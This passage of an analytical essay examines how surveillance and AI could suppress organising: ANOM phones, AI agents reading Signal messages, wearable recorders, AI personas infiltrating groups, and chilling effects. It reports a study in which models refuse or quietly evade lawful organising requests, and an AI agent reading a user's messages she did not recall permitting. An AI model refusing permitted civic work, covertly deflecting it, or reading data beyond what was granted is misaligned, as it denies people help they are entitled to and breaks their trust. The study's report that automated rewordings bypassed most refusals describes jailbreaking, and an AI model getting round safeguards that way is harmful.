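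A less scrupulous controller could offer a "secure" phone to a whole population and see who bought one. That would identify the people with the most to hide, along with many who merely dislike being watched.

ANOM closed when the foreign court orders ran out on 7 June 2021. American University suggests other possible reasons for closing it, including protecting the informant and showing criminals that no phone was safe. If the FBI wanted to frighten criminals, it had to give up its source of information, because nobody would plan a crime on ANOM after the announcement. A controller can't keep collecting what people say on a channel for long if it also deters them by destroying their trust in it.

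### Assistants that read the screen

Criminals who no longer trust specialist phones can use Signal, a free messaging app with end-to-end encryption. On 17 November 2026, Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "Signal"* (2026) reported that AI agents had written more than six million lines of machine-checked proof about the security of Signal's protocol. Three days later, Signal warned that AI assistants could get around that protection.

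Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones. The receiving phone must decrypt the message to display it, and other software may then be able to read it. Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* lists notifications, screenshots, accessibility tools and files among the things the operating system controls.

Reuters reported that an employee of Meta was using the company's new AI agent, Muse, on her own phone when it reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal. She did not recall allowing it to read other apps. Reuters then tested Muse with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used tools meant for people with disabilities to open Signal, take screenshots and extract the text. The same requests failed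 on an iPhone, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*.

Meta replied that an agent has to see people's computers to work for them, and that Muse uses only permissions they explicitly grant. Google also pointed out that users must deliberately allow access to notifications, though it was considering more controls. Apple closed the route Muse had used on its laptops and introduced new permissions for agents. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) reports that these permissions offer similar abilities with more warnings.

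Signal is at least as worried about assistants that Apple and Google build into the operating system. It now blocks screenshots by default on the latest iPhones. On Android it turns the block on when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, but it can't detect this on every phone. Signal has no reliable block for Macs, and an agent might still find messages in a device's files, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*. Users can also tell Apple's Siri AI to ignore particular apps.

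These protections work only if the operating system enforces them. That is good enough against Meta on an iPhone, because Apple has its own reasons to restrict Meta. In a dispute with the European Commission over rival assistants, Apple (2026) said in June that the risks of giving AI systems deep access to devices were growing quickly. But if the controller supplied the operating system, it could ignore Signal's block.

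A group chat appears on every member's screen, so one person's assistant can expose everyone, as It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* points out. If each member independently has a given chance of carrying a device that records the conversation, the chance that nobody does falls quickly with the size of the group:

| People in the conversation | 1 in 20 has a recording device | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 |
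|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 56% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 24% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |

This is the formula used earlier for informers, but the person using the assistant hasn't betrayed anyone. She may have wanted help answering her sister.

An assistant's notes also have to reach the controller before they can harm the group. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Politico, reports that Udbhav Tiwari of Signal warned that governments could demand the data from technology companies instead of breaking encryption. Apple, Google and Microsoft declined to comment. Investigators can already get encrypted chats by seizing a phone. After an indictment of protesters in Minneapolis cited their Signal messages, the Freedom of the Press Foundation judged in *Signal chats cited in Minneapolis protest indictment* that the authorities had probably used at least one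 defendant's device. If an assistant stored messages on a company's server, the authorities could get them without seizing a phone.

### When speech leaves a record

Oral networks survived most earlier controls because speech left no record. Software that transcribes meetings creates one, as do pendants and glasses that record their wearer's day. No one has to plant a microphone in the room when wearers buy these devices themselves and bring them along, even to dinner.

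The table above applies to speech too. If one person in 20 wears a recorder, news that passes through a chain of six people has a 74% chance of never being recorded. If one in five wears one, the chance is 26%. A speaker can be recorded without owning a recorder, and may not notice that somebody nearby has one.

Unlike an informer, a recording also lets the controller search a conversation again after learning more. George Wilson in Charleston had to understand Rolla Bennett's hints on the spot before he could report them. If Wilson had instead been wearing a recorder, the authorities could have left the conversation unread until they learned what the hints meant, then searched for everyone recorded using the same words. The cost of reading would hardly limit such searches. People who talk near a recorder therefore have to worry about what the controller may learn later.

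Friends can get some protection by asking each other to leave recorders in another room, and they can learn something from a refusal. Workers required to wear a camera and an earpiece, as in the economy Cotra and Lee imagined, couldn't take them off during a shift. They would have to wait until after work to talk, and any recorders people wore at home could still pick up the conversation.

### Strangers who may be software

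Ball (2026), *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, is a journalist's account of how an American government might use AI to defeat protests against immigration raids. In the scenario, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that claim to live in different cities. They post for months to build a history, then join the Signal and Telegram groups where residents organise. They collect meeting places, times and careless remarks, so the police know the plan before the protest starts. Other software matches usernames to real people.

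Ball calls this a near-future hypothetical. He argues that the necessary technology already exists and is widely used, and that the government can lawfully buy the data needed to identify anonymous accounts. The investigation of Hacker News users described earlier supports his point about identification. The claim that personas would easily win the trust of protest groups is conjecture. ANOM shows that police can win the trust of suspicious people at scale, but it relied on respected criminals to persuade them.

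A persona can't come to a meeting, lend someone a car or have gone to school with a member's cousin. A group could keep personas out by admitting only people whom a member had met in person, but that would also exclude most strangers who wanted to help. Each Stasi informer had to be a real person with a plausible reason to be there, whereas a controller can run enough personas to try every open group in the country, and open groups grow fastest.

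People might stop recruiting strangers even if few of those strangers were personas. Suppose an organiser thinks being reported is 99 times as bad as gaining a genuine recruit is good. Approaching a stranger is then worthwhile only if the chance that the stranger is a persona is below 1%. Because they can't measure that chance, a few well-publicised cases could stop the organiser.

Doubt about who is real also weakens promises when everyone is real. Suppose the ten labourers with thresholds from 0 to 9 use a group chat to promise to stop work, and each promises once enough others have. If everyone assumes that half the promises are fake, the labourer with a threshold of 1 counts the first promise as only half and stays silent, so the eight with higher thresholds stay silent too. A bolder group, with two people at each threshold from 0 to 4, would still reach ten promises under the same suspicion.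 Doubt therefore does the most damage where support was only just sufficient.

A crowd in the street is much harder to fake. The people who joined the march around Leipzig could see that the others were real. But somebody has to come out first, and online promises would be a less reliable sign that others will come.

Besides listening, a persona could recommend an obviously reckless plan and note who agreed, or start the kind of quarrel that Stasi officers used to arrange between friends. Both tactics would make members more suspicious and less likely to welcome the next persona. A controller that wanted information would therefore keep its personas quiet and helpful, but it might be happy for them to be caught if its aim was instead to stop people organising.

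### Assistants that won't help people organise

An AI system can also interfere by refusing a person's request. Liu and colleagues, whose tests of ten models were mentioned at the start, wrote 216 political requests that differed in controlled ways. Some asked for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people. The requests represented both supporters and opponents of the government. The same request came in three versions, set in Chinese cities, in Washington and Atlanta, or in invented places. All the activities were lawful and nonviolent.

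| Share of requests refused | Set in China | Set in the US | Invented place | Organising others | Expressing a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four US-developed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese model Kimi answered the same petition request differently depending on the city named. It gave a practical plan for a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for a Chinese one. Among Chinese-developed models, refusals of requests that favoured the government rose from 23.6% for opinions to 53.7% for organising. For non-political requests, the rise was only eight percentage points, so a general reluctance to help with organising doesn't fully explain the difference.

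US-developed models also refused requests about organising more often than requests about opinion, though at much lower rates and almost entirely when the request concerned China. They refused none of the requests set in American cities. A controller that wanted to discourage organising at home would get little help from these models as they stand.

When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the models avoided helping without openly refusing in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. They changed the subject, hedged heavily or recommended official channels. A user who gets a vague answer may conclude that their plan was vague. Refusals are also private, so thousands of people could be refused help with the same petition without learning that others had asked.

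A determined person can probably get round many of these refusals, and anyone who can write can draft a leaflet without a model. In a separate test using requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging an election, an automated search for new wordings overcame 74.5% of the refusals by Chinese-developed models in English. Liu and colleagues describe that result as preliminary.

An assistant that carries messages between people could do more harm than one that refuses to write them. Suppose everyone in a workers' group reads the chat through a personal summary. If the summaries leave out a proposed meeting, few people will come. Even if every summary includes it, a worker can't be sure that the others' summaries do, so the meeting may not be common knowledge. Liu and colleagues did not test anything like this. People could defend themselves by reading the original messages, as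 long as the phone still shows them and the group doesn't need AI to translate them.

### What people stop trying

The methods described so far are ways to stop plans that people already have. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, an essay published by Schneier on Security in July 2026, argues that monitoring will also prevent people from forming new ideas about how to live. It draws on a book by Jon Penney about chilling effects, meaning the things people stop saying or doing because they fear the consequences. Surveillance, punishments aimed at a particular person, uncertainty about the rules and the presence of authority all have this effect. The essay claims that these effects add up, and that AI combines all of them.

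Its main example is the change in attitudes to same-sex relationships and marijuana. At first people regarded both as immoral, and the law banned them. Then many came to accept them while they were still illegal, and later the law changed. That acceptance depended on people who broke the law and showed others that no disaster followed. If a system had caught every offender immediately, there would have been few examples to change anyone's mind.

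The argument explains why perfect enforcement could be harmful even in a country with decent courts and no labour camps. It is hard to test because nobody can count the experiments people decided against. There are also good reasons to doubt that the effect would be as complete as the essay suggests.

People get used to being watched, but those who ignored cameras that hardly anyone monitored may behave differently when every offence brings an instant fine. Ball notes that life in London has continued largely unchanged despite its many cameras, and that most of the world shrugged when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013. Ball's explanation is that hardly anyone looked at the London footage and the agency could not analyse what it collected.

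Monitoring can also provoke the people it is meant to quieten, as secret police surveillance did in communist Poland. But the surveillance in Poland led to open protest, whereas a new way of living usually begins among a few people in private.

Another reply is that a bad law may survive only because the police enforce it loosely. If cameras had caught every marijuana smoker, millions of voters would have been fined or had a relative who was, and the law might have changed sooner. This is plausible for a common offence in a democracy. Decades of mass prosecutions under South Africa's pass laws had no such effect, because the people prosecuted could not vote. Same-sex couples could vote in many places, but they were few and had to persuade others.

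The chilling effect is therefore likely to be strongest for small groups with unpopular ideas, and the essay's argument depends on a strong effect there. The essay says that countries can still prevent this by banning facial recognition, limiting data retention and regulating AI, but those remedies assume that the public has power over the controller.

### Two people and no phone

If two friends leave their devices at home and talk in a field, no assistant reads their screens and no recorder transcribes what they say. Each also knows that the other isn't a persona supplied by the controller. They may still be wrong to trust each other, and in a place like Xinjiang, leaving their phones at home could bring an officer to their door. But if they have visited each other for years, another visit reveals little, as when LaRoche ate with Bennett and Amaretta in Charleston.

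Suppose each of these groups has five people, and each member has one trusted friend in another group whom they meet once a week. If every friendship leads to a group that hasn't heard the news, it reaches five more groups in the first week, 20 in the second, 80 in the third and 320 in the fourth. Counting the first group, that makes 426 groups, or 2,130 people, within a month.

Real friendships overlap, so many of those conversations would be with people who had already heard. If each new group reached only two more the following week, the total after four weeks would be 31 groups, or 155 people. That might be enough to stop work at a power plant, but not across a country.

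Secrecy would be harder to achieve than speed. In the larger network, if each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of informing, the chance that nobody does is 12%. If each of the 425 conversations between groups has a 1% chance of being overheard by some device, the chance that none is overheard is 1.4%. Small groups limit what each person can reveal about the others, so one leak needn't expose everybody, though it can still expose the date.

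The people at the edge of the network also know only who told them. To find out whether enough others will act, they have to wait for replies to come back the same way, which takes another month and gives every informer a second chance to report the plan. The groups could meet together instead, but that would be the large gathering they were trying to avoid.

A date and place that everybody already knows can replace much of this communication, as the Monday prayers did in Leipzig. Each small group then only has to decide whether to go. A controller could lock the church, but it would have more trouble abolishing shift changes, market days and funerals while it still needed people to work.

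Long distances are harder to cover. East German pastors could revive an old friendship, but two power-plant crews 500 miles apart may have no friend in common and no reason to visit each other. Someone would have to travel between them and persuade strangers that he was who he claimed to be. They could confirm his story by phone, but the controller would hear the call.
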